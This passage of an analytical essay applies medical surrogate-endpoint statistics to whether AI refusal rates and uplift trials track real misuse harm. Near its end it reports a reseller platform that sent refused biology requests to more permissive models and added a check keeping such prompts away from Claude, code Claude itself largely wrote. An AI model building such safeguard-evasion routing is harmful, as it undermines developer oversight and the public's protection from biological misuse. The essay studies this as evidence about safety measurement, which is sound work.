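One explanation for the weak result is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing what a healthy cell looks like or how to avoid contaminating a dish. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not improve results much.

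But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back through the chat transcripts and notebooks to see how much this mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task, which starts with a problem that can be solved entirely at a computer. Participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to join, and by what method.

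The notebooks show that many failures in the model group began before the bench work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in that group who ordered materials had ordered the right pieces, but only 12 made the correct DNA, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench. Many of the 56, however, had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 reached the hands-on step with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started with a workable plan.

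The 41% may overestimate how well beginners would do with good advice, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also can't show how much the two groups would have differed with better advice. Still, bad advice on this task fits a pattern in the original data. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and a larger share of the model group reached each stage except the last stage of DNA assembly.

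Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. The 1.4-fold estimate comes from models current in the summer of 2025, so applying it to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that the quality of the advice makes no difference.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), a second study from early 2026, found much more uplift. The researchers, mainly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each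 under one of the two conditions.

The headline result, that participants with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high, or about 12 percentage points higher. Participants with models still got most of the answers wrong, but so did the experts on these tests. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, beginners with models averaged 27.7%, beginners without them 5.1%, and experts with only the internet 22.2%.

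Models gave no benefit on only one set of problems, a long virology exercise for which everyone received the key research paper. The group without models scored slightly higher, 0.582 against 0.534. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect this is because participants didn't have to find the paper themselves, which may be where a model helps most. A trial will find less uplift if it gives its control group better materials, such as a good textbook.

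In the same study, 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of having trouble getting past safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder this kind of misuse, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The figure comes from an analysis, mostly by AI annotators, of what participants wrote as they worked, so someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and never mentioned it would count as having had no trouble. Many of the questions were also ordinary biology that a model has no reason to refuse. To measure the effect of the safeguards, the researchers would have needed to vary them between participants.

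Zhang, Knight and colleagues also suggest that a refusal may deter a determined user less than a plausible wrong answer, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The laboratory trial makes this believable, since participants spent weeks working with the wrong pieces of DNA. A judge scoring for refusals would have counted those wrong answers as full compliance, even though some left the user worse off.

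### Why the results differ

Both studies used roughly the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Participants working on a computer can submit the model's answer unchanged, while those in a laboratory still have to carry out the steps by hand. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often beat the people using them, so a beginner who simply copied the model would have done well on many of the questions.

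The computer study also counted each correct answer as a success, while the main outcome in the laboratory study was finishing three demanding tasks within eight weeks. A participant who got much better at growing cells would still not meet that outcome if their DNA assembly didn't work.

The split between digital and physical work doesn't explain everything, however, because nearly half of the people who ordered materials in the laboratory trial made a mistake at a step that needed no laboratory skill. In the computer study, participants with models scored 0.778 on a programming task about DNA fragments, and those without scored 0.167. The tasks differed, but the participants in the computer study could program, and some had experience writing prompts. Knowing how to question a model and check its answers may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

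### Novices or experts

That possibility leads to the objection that beginners were the wrong people for both studies to test. The review argues that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained biologists also start much closer to being able to do serious harm. On this view, a trial of undergraduates learning basic lab skills could find no effect while the real danger grew among people who already have those skills.

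The usual reply is that there are far more untrained people than virologists, so even a very small added chance of success for each of them could matter as much as a larger one for a few experts. Experts also have less to gain on work they can already do. When Anthropic had more than a dozen experts test Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

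Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different factors. Experts have a smaller *N* and probably a larger *S*, and their *d* could be larger or smaller. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the models' effect on the cell task and found no clear sign that it did, but almost everyone in their trial was a novice. None of these studies estimates how many people in either group would try to hurt anyone.

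Anthropic's tests now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. This is because the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, as MCNAIR notes in an outside review of Anthropic's decision on chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants and involve outside groups.

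The trials so far are small. In one for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, without its usual safeguards, averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so by the graders' rule, none would have worked if followed as written, despite the better scores. A real team could find and fix its mistakes along the way, and starting with four instead of six might save it months, but the trial didn't measure this.

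The latest exercise accompanied Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates are opinions, and a control group would be a better guide to what would have happened without the model. Still, the results suggest that the time saved is growing faster than the quality of the plans.

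### Uplift is also a surrogate

Uplift is closer to harm than a refusal rate is, because it concerns what people can do rather than what a model writes. But it is still a surrogate endpoint. Nobody in these trials meant to hurt anyone, and the trials don't measure how many people would attempt harm or how bad a successful attempt would be. Developers publish some cases of real misuse, but these aren't enough to estimate either quantity for rare catastrophes.

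Even uplift is measured on a proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies by measuring uplift on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks, then testing whether uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. Their thresholds are low and inconsistent. The main text suggests, as an example, that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, while the appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6%. A larger problem is that the check needs results from the dangerous task. Researchers can get those for mild harms, or for tasks only slightly more sensitive than the proxy, but not for releasing a pathogen.

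Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Mythos Preview that the step from measured uplift to real-world risk depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials. One attempt to quantify that step relies on forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage.

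The researchers then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, so they associated a fivefold uplift with roughly a twofold increase in risk. The increase in risk may be smaller than the uplift partly because the question also covered laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a malicious beginner can use a chatbot. The estimates are also guesses about an event too rare for anyone to check them against a track record. The same forecasters had overestimated the main results of the real trial. Their median forecast for completing the core tasks was 27% of the model group, about five times the actual share, and 12% of the internet group, nearly twice the actual share.

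## When one measure can stand for another

Refusal rates and uplift both stand in for harm. Either one is useful for judging a safeguard change only if it predicts the change's effect on harm. Medical statisticians have been developing ways to test such predictions since the 1980s. They write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate endpoint and *T* for the true endpoint. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, *Z* is whether a patient got the drug, *S* is the patient's blood pressure, and *T* is whether the patient had a stroke.

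To study refusals, we look at attempts at misuse instead of patients. *Z* is 0 under the old safeguards and 1 under the new ones. *S* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, and *T* is 1 if the attempt ends in harm.

*S* can stand for *T* only if the effect of *Z* on *S* reliably predicts the effect of *Z* on *T*. An association between *S* and *T*, with refused attempts doing less harm than answered ones, is not enough. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) attributes past failures of surrogates mainly to the belief that such an association is sufficient.

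### Prentice's criteria

The first formal standard came from the statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. He would call *S* a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects *S* is also a valid way of testing whether it affects *T*. In practice, this comes down to four criteria:

- *Z* affects *S*.
- *Z* affects *T*.
- *S* goes with *T*.
- *T* is independent of *Z* given *S*.

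The fourth is the most important. In symbols, it is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*),

which means that once we know *S*, learning *Z* tells us nothing more about *T*.

For refusal rate to stand in for misuse harm, a safeguard change can move attempts from answered to refused, but the share of each group that ends in harm has to stay the same. Many realistic changes would break this rule. If the developer also starts banning accounts, harm may fall among answered attempts. If the developer trains the model to leave dangerous details out of its answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, answered attempts become less dangerous, but the refusal rate does not reflect the improvement. Harm can also fall by less than the refusals suggest. If the old model refused only clumsy requests and the new one also refuses capable people, the refused group now includes more people who can succeed without the model.

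Prentice acknowledged that real surrogates rarely meet such a strict standard. It is also hard to show that one does. The fourth criterion requires that there be no difference, but a small trial may miss a difference that exists. The second criterion excludes trials in which the treatment had no effect on *T*, even though a trial in which neither *S* nor *T* changed is consistent with a good surrogate. Meeting the criteria for one treatment also doesn't show that a surrogate meets them for others, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes. Evidence that refusal rate is a good surrogate for testing a new filter would not automatically apply to a new round of refusal training.

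The criteria also concern averages across people. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, constructed an example in which the fourth criterion holds exactly and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of people do worse than they would have without it. Similarly, a safeguard change could reduce total harm while causing harm to some people who would otherwise have been safe.

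### The surrogate paradox

A safeguard change can meet the first three criteria and still increase harm. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model under an old policy and 1,000 under a new one. When the model answers, 2% of attempts succeed. When it refuses, some people give up and others get help from another model or source, which is called displacement. Those who go elsewhere succeed 5% of the time, perhaps because the other source is less careful or only the most determined people look for one. Under the new policy, refusals are so frequent that more people switch.

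| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answered attempts | 500 | 100 |
| Harms from answered attempts | 10 | 2 |
| Refused attempts | 500 | 900 |
| Share of refused users who go elsewhere | 20% | 35% |
| Harms from refused attempts | 5 | 15.75 |
| Total harms | 15 | 17.75 |
| Harm rate, answered | 2% | 2% |
| Harm rate, refused | 1% | 1.75% |

Under the new policy, the model refuses 90% of attempts instead of 50%. Refused attempts do less harm than answered ones under both policies, yet total harm rises by 18%. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

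If we treat these as true rates, the first three of Prentice's criteria hold. The policy affects refusals, it affects harm, and refusals go with less harm. The fourth fails because the harm rate among refused attempts rises from 1% to 1.75%. When it does hold, and the surrogate has only two values, the effect on harm follows from a simple product:

change in harm rate = (change in share refused) × (harm rate if refused − harm rate if answered).

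With the old policy's figures, that is 0.40 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.004, or four fewer harms per 1,000 attempts. A developer with data from the old policy alone would expect 11 harms under the new one. The new policy results in 6.75 more than that because the share of people who go elsewhere rises from 20% to 35%, which adds 135 people. Harm would be equal under the two policies if the share under the new one were about 29%. Judging how realistic these shares are requires evidence from real cases of displacement.

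Comparing the two policies directly would reveal the problem, but a trial would need about 33,000 attempts under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15 and 17.75 harms per 1,000 attempts.

The surrogate paradox can occur without displacement. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007), which named the paradox, showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets other formal definitions, including one that requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats the 2007 paper's numerical example about drugs that correct an irregular heartbeat.

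In that example, 70% of patients almost always survive, whether or not the drug corrects their heartbeat. The drug raises the share of these patients with a normal rhythm from 2% to 99%. The other 30% nearly always survive with a normal rhythm and never without one. Among them, the drug lowers the share with a normal rhythm from 98% to 79%. Across all patients, the share with a normal rhythm rises from 31% to 93%, mostly because the drug corrects the heartbeat in people who would have lived anyway, while survival falls from about 97% to 93%.

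A new filter could have the same problem. It might raise the refusal rate by catching nearly every crude request from people who would never have managed to hurt anyone, but it could also increase harm by missing a few more requests from skilled people who disguise theirs as ordinary work.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, studied when this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes the resulting advice as three questions:

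- Could the treatment harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The surrogate is safer to use if the answer to all three questions is "probably not", but that answer is hard to give for refusals. The skilled attackers in the filter example are a reason to worry about the third question. The second is also a concern, because people who are good at getting a model to answer may also be good at committing the crime. Refused attempts would then lead to less harm than answered ones even if the refusals prevented nothing.

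### The proportion explained

Another approach is to estimate how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the total effect of *Z* on *T*, and β*ₛ* the effect that remains after adjusting for *S*. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β*ₛ*) / β.

Suppose a safeguard change prevents 10 harms per 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that the difference in harm with and without the change falls to 2 per 1,000 when refused attempts are compared only with refused attempts, and answered only with answered. The proportion explained (PE) is then (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. If refusal met Prentice's fourth criterion, the remaining difference, βₛ, would be 0 and PE would be 100%.

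The main weakness is the division by β. As Molenberghs and colleagues explain, the result is unstable when the total effect is close to zero, and its confidence interval is usually wide unless the trial is very large or the effect very strong. Despite its name, PE can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. In the worked example, β is 2.75 extra harms per 1,000 attempts, and a standard regression that adjusts for refusals gives a β*ₛ* of about 5.96, so PE is about −117%. This happens because the regression estimates that refusals reduce harm, which makes the increase attributed to the policy after adjustment larger than the total increase. The regression also assumes that the policy has the same effect on answered and refused attempts, when it has no effect on answered attempts and raises the harm rate among refused ones.

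### Individual-level and trial-level association

Since about 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues have promoted a different test that uses many trials instead of one. For patient *j* in trial *i*, they write

*S*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ + αᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢ + βᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *f*ᵢⱼ.

Here *m*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are the average outcomes without the treatment in trial *i*, αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and βᵢ is its effect on the true endpoint. The terms *e*ᵢⱼ and *f*ᵢⱼ measure how far a patient's outcomes are from their group's average.

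The individual-level association is the squared correlation between *e* and *f*. It is high if patients with better surrogate values than others on the same treatment also have better outcomes. The trial-level association, in its simpler form, is the squared correlation between the treatment effects:

*R*²(trial) = Cov(α, β)² / [Var(α) × Var(β)].

*R*² is high if larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. For refusals, each safeguard change counts as a trial, αᵢ is how much the change raises the refusal rate, and βᵢ is how much it changes harm. On a graph with one dot per change, an *R*² of 1 means the dots lie exactly on a line, and an *R*² of 0 means a straight line through them has no predictive value. A high *R*² doesn't by itself mean that more refusals are better, because the line could slope the wrong way.

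Breast cancer research shows how much the two associations can differ. When patients have drug treatment before surgery and no invasive cancer remains in the tissue removed, doctors call the result a pathological complete response. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, review an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had a much lower risk of recurrence, death or a similar event than patients without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level *R*² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a drug that produced more complete responses didn't predictably lead to fewer relapses.

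Critics objected that 12 trials were too few and that the treatments and tumors varied too much. Some concluded that the individual-level association was enough to justify the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject that conclusion even if the analysis was flawed, because only a comparison across trials can show whether treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. They also give an example where both associations are strong. In eight trials of a drug given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, the time patients lived without a recurrence had an individual-level correlation of 0.90 with overall survival and a trial-level *R*² of 0.85.

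They attribute failures like the first mainly to people reacting to the surrogate. A doctor who sees that a tumor hasn't responded may prescribe more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that works, patients on the drug that produced fewer complete responses can live just as long. Similarly, someone who sees a refusal can reword the request or go elsewhere. In both cases, the reaction weakens the link between the surrogate and the outcome.

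The link can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease gets worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level *R*² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest the link weakened because more effective treatments had become available for patients to take after the disease got worse. The link between refusal rate and misuse harm could weaken in a similar way if more capable models become available to people whom one developer refuses.

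### How strong is strong enough

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) quotes the cut-offs that Germany's health technology agency, IQWiG, uses. The agency considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for *R*² is at least 0.72, and doesn't accept it as valid if the lower end is 0.49 or less.

| Surrogate and true endpoint | Trial-level *R*² | 95% interval | IQWiG category |
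|---|---|---|---|
| Early colorectal trials: time to worsening, survival | 0.98 | 0.88–1.00 | High |
| HER2-positive breast cancer: time without recurrence, survival | 0.85 | 0.67–1.00 | Medium |
| Later colorectal trials: time to worsening, survival | 0.46 | 0.24–0.68 | Not valid |
| Breast cancer: complete response, time without an event | 0.03 | 0.00–0.25 | Not valid |

Medicine often falls short of this standard. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug approvals from 1992 to 2019 that relied on surrogates. For 61% of them, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival.

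Weir and Taylor also describe a three-level scale of evidence for surrogates. Level 3, the weakest, is a plausible mechanism. Level 2 is an observed association between the surrogate and the outcome, and level 1 is evidence from randomized trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Refusal rates meet level 3, because withholding help should stop some people. Level 2 would require records of what users did after a model refused or answered them, and level 1 would require a set of safeguard changes with measured effects on harm.

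### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level *R*² describes the whole set of trials, but a developer has to decide about one safeguard change. For that decision, the developer can use the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint at a stated level of confidence.

Suppose past changes show harm falling by 2% for every 10-point rise in the refusal rate, and 95% of changes have an effect within 3 percentage points of that prediction. A 10-point rise then predicts an effect between a 5% fall in harm and a 1% increase. A 15-point rise predicts a fall of between 0% and 6%, so the surrogate threshold effect is 15 points. If the effects had been within 10 percentage points of the prediction instead of 3, the threshold would be 50 points, a rise that is impossible for a model that already refuses 90% of the prompts.

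The calculation assumes that the next change resembles past ones. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, relax that assumption and estimate the probability that a treatment with a good surrogate result is harmful. They fit a curve relating the surrogate to the outcome in earlier studies and measure how much it varies from study to study. Then they generate hundreds of curves with similar variation, apply them to the surrogate data from the new study, and count how often the predicted treatment effect is negative. Because they still estimate the curve's variation from past studies, the method may underestimate the risk from a completely new kind of treatment.

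### Software companies' version of the problem

Companies that build products on language models face a similar decision. They can score a new version on a fixed set of tasks within hours, or run an A/B test, which randomly gives some customers the new version and others the old one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) uses trial-level association to work out when the task scores can replace the A/B test. The true endpoints are commercial, such as clicks or resolved support tickets, so the paper provides no evidence about misuse, but its method could apply to refusals.

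Schultzberg shows with two constructed examples that neither Prentice's condition nor trial-level association implies the other. In the first, each product change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's fourth criterion holds within every test. But a higher score improves the outcome for half of the changes and worsens it for the other half, and the size of the rise in the score doesn't predict which will happen. In the second, every change has the same effect on the outcome as on the score, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome across changes. Within each test, however, an individual's score is only a noisy indicator of the change's effect, so knowing which version they received still helps predict the outcome, and the fourth criterion fails.

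Prentice's criteria require the surrogate *S* and the true endpoint *T* for the same misuse attempt. Refusal benchmarks can't meet this requirement, because researchers write the prompts and no misuse attempt follows from them. Trial-level association requires only each safeguard change's effect on the benchmark and its effect on harm, so a benchmark could be a valid surrogate even if no misuser ever sees it.

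Schultzberg's decision rule has three outcomes. The company ships a change without an A/B test if the score implies at most a chosen risk, such as 10%, that the true effect is zero or negative. It drops the change if the chance of a positive effect is at most 10%, and tests everything in between. If effects follow a normal distribution, the threshold for shipping is

*s*\* = μ*ₛ* + (*z*√*v* − μ*ₜ*) × *A* / *C*,

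where μ*ₛ* and μ*ₜ* are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and *C* is the covariance of those effects. *A* is the variance of the measured effects on the score, *v* is the variance in the outcome effect that the score can't explain, and *z* is 1.28 for a 10% risk. In the paper's example of a customer support program, the formula gives 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465, or about 2.94 percentage points.

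| Trial-level *R*² | Shipping threshold | Ship | Drop | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an *R*² of 0.9, the company has to test more than half of its changes. A company can do that when the outcome is a resolved support ticket. For misuse, the equivalent test would have to count harms, which developers hope to avoid counting by measuring the refusal rate instead.

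The paper also identifies several ways to get the association wrong, including combining different kinds of changes. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score predicts nothing (*R*² of 0 in each), but one group has higher average effects on both the score and the outcome. Pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81. He considers comparisons between different models the extreme case. If developers whose models refuse more also saw less misuse, that wouldn't show that raising one model's refusal rate reduces misuse.

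The judge's error rates may also differ between the two versions. If they are the same for both, the errors only shrink the measured difference. But in one example, a judge that is three points worse at recognizing good answers from the new version turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points. Scoring more tasks doesn't help, because the judge keeps making the same error. A developer comparing refusal rates before and after a change could have this problem if the new model refuses in a style that the judge tends to misclassify.

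A good association can also break down after the company starts relying on it. In a simulation, developers find changes that raise the score without helping customers. The share of shipped changes with zero or negative benefit rises to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. The remaining A/B tests reveal the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because they cover changes with middling scores, while most of the damage comes from changes with high scores. When the company also tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped on the score alone, it detects the problem in 96% of runs.

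Schultzberg tried the method on real data from 183 headline experiments by the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The trial-level *R*² was 0.023, so the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. Measurement noise can't account for the low value, because the noise was modest and the estimate corrects for it. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

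A weak result isn't surprising, since a clear headline can satisfy a reader's curiosity without a click. A rating designed to predict clicks might have done better. The result shows that a score can be precise and still have almost no value for predicting the outcome, though it doesn't show that such scores usually fail. The same could be true of a refusal rate, even if a developer has measured it with thousands of prompts and a reliable judge.

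## Refusals that leave harm unchanged

A surrogate can improve while the true endpoint stays the same. In medicine, researchers often discover this after accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug in the US on surrogate evidence but requires it to complete a trial confirming the benefit. Two drugs approved this way, one for a liver disease and one to prevent early births, failed their confirmatory trials and are no longer sold in the US.

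### Obeticholic acid and Makena

In primary biliary cholangitis, the immune system attacks the small bile ducts of the liver. Bile builds up, and over the years the damage can lead to cirrhosis and the need for a transplant. Doctors track the disease with a blood test for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme whose level rises when bile drains poorly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved obeticholic acid, sold as Ocaliva, in May 2016 because it lowered this level. The POISE trial tested the drug in 216 patients. *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis* gives the trial's target as an enzyme level below 1.67 times the upper limit of normal, a fall of at least 15% in that level, and normal bilirubin. In the trial, 46% of patients on one dosing schedule and 47% on another met the target, compared with 10% on placebo.

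In the confirmatory trial, COBALT, 168 patients took the drug and 166 took placebo. About 29% of each group died, had a liver transplant or showed signs of liver failure, according to Fiorucci, Urbani and colleagues (2025), in *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists*. In September 2024, FDA advisers voted 13 to 1 that the available data did not verify a benefit, and the agency refused full approval that November, according to HCPLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Obeticholic Acid (Ocaliva), Denies Full Approval for PBC* (2024). The drug's maker, Intercept Pharmaceuticals (2025), says it left the US market on November 14, 2025, and pharmaphorum's *Intercept pulls Ocaliva off the market in the US* adds that the FDA had requested the withdrawal. The European Union had already revoked its approval in 2024.

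COBALT's results are hard to interpret. The *Austrian Society of Gastroenterology and Hepatology (ÖGGH) consensus on primary biliary cholangitis* notes that the trial ended early, partly because many people in the placebo group dropped out. Fiorucci, who co-founded Intercept, and his co-authors point out that some participants could work out which group they were in, and that some, mostly on placebo, switched to the commercial drug. If enough of the placebo group takes the drug, the two groups will have similar results even if it works. An earlier analysis compared POISE patients with untreated patients in two registries and estimated that the drug cut the risk of transplant or death by about 70%. But that comparison was not randomized, and people who join a trial may be healthier or better cared for than people in a registry.

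Other evidence suggests that the drug did harm. FDA's *Serious liver injury being observed in patients without cirrhosis taking Ocaliva* (2024) covers only the COBALT patients for whom the label recommended the drug. Seven of 81 on the drug needed a transplant, compared with one of 68 on placebo, and that patient had switched to commercial Ocaliva two years earlier. Another four patients on the drug died, as did one on placebo. The hazard ratio for transplant or death was 4.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 22.09, so the increase in risk could be negligible or very large. Across the whole trial, the surrogate improved and the outcome didn't, but for these patients obeticholic acid may belong with the drugs that raised deaths.

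Makena was a weekly injection of the hormone hydroxyprogesterone caproate for pregnant women who had already had one baby too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women that used early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health. In that trial, 36% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women. In the treated group, 5.6% of babies died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

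Makena is an indirect example because PROLONG found no effect on the surrogate either. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks. The first trial's result may have been due to chance, or the drug may have helped only women at very high risk, since early births were much more common in that trial's placebo group than in PROLONG's. Refusal rates can mislead in the same way if a safeguard change works on one list of prompts but not on another.

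Even a real effect on either surrogate might not have helped patients, because both outcomes depend on things the surrogate doesn't measure. Alkaline phosphatase reflects how well bile drains, but a drug can damage the liver in other ways. In rats with blocked bile ducts, obeticholic acid worsened the liver injury and increased deaths. Fiorucci and his co-authors suggest that the drug may be toxic to rodents partly because it suppresses a protein that liver cells use to clear dangerous concentrations of bile acids. Birth at 36 weeks is far less dangerous for a newborn than birth at 26, and babies also fall ill for reasons unrelated to when they were born. A drug that only moved births from 36 weeks to 37 would improve the surrogate but leave most babies no better off.

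A refusal also blocks only one route to harm. People whom a model refuses can still get what they wanted elsewhere, much as the placebo patients got Ocaliva by prescription.

### Asking another model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed public evidence of displacement. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, weapons and biology.

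In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The filter blocked every exchange connected with the request, which counts as complete success by refusal rate. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, and had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

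Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. They also added an automated test that failed if the kind of prompt Claude rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce over-refusal. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so this is evidence that refused users found help elsewhere, not that anyone was hurt.

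Some users run models locally, so no developer can cut them off. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but did not affect the platform, which was already in use.

How much displacement matters depends on how many people go elsewhere and how good the other source is. Let *d* again be what the model's help adds to the chance of success, *w* the share of refused people who get help elsewhere, and *d*′ what that help adds. Each refused attempt then adds *w* × *d*′ to the chance of success instead of *d*, so the share of the model's added harm that a refusal prevents is

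1 − *w* × *d*′ / *d*.

The table uses invented numbers.

| Refused people who get help elsewhere | Value of that help, compared with the model's | Added harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 80% |
| 90% | Equal | 10% |
| 90% | Half | 55% |
| 100% | Equal | 0% |

The refusal rate could be 99% in every row. The formula also assumes that the people who go elsewhere are typical. If they are the most capable ones, refusals prevent less harm than the formula suggests.

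We can't estimate *w* from Anthropic's report, which describes cases that the company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic calls these cases notable and novel rather than typical. We would need to know how many people Claude refused over the same period and what each did next. People who gave up leave nothing to investigate, and those who moved to another company's model are just as hard to detect. The report's closest thing to a denominator is a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but covered only people who were still using Claude.

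The cases establish that displacement happens and that some people want it enough to build software for it, but they are not evidence that most refused users go elsewhere.

### Requests that look ordinary

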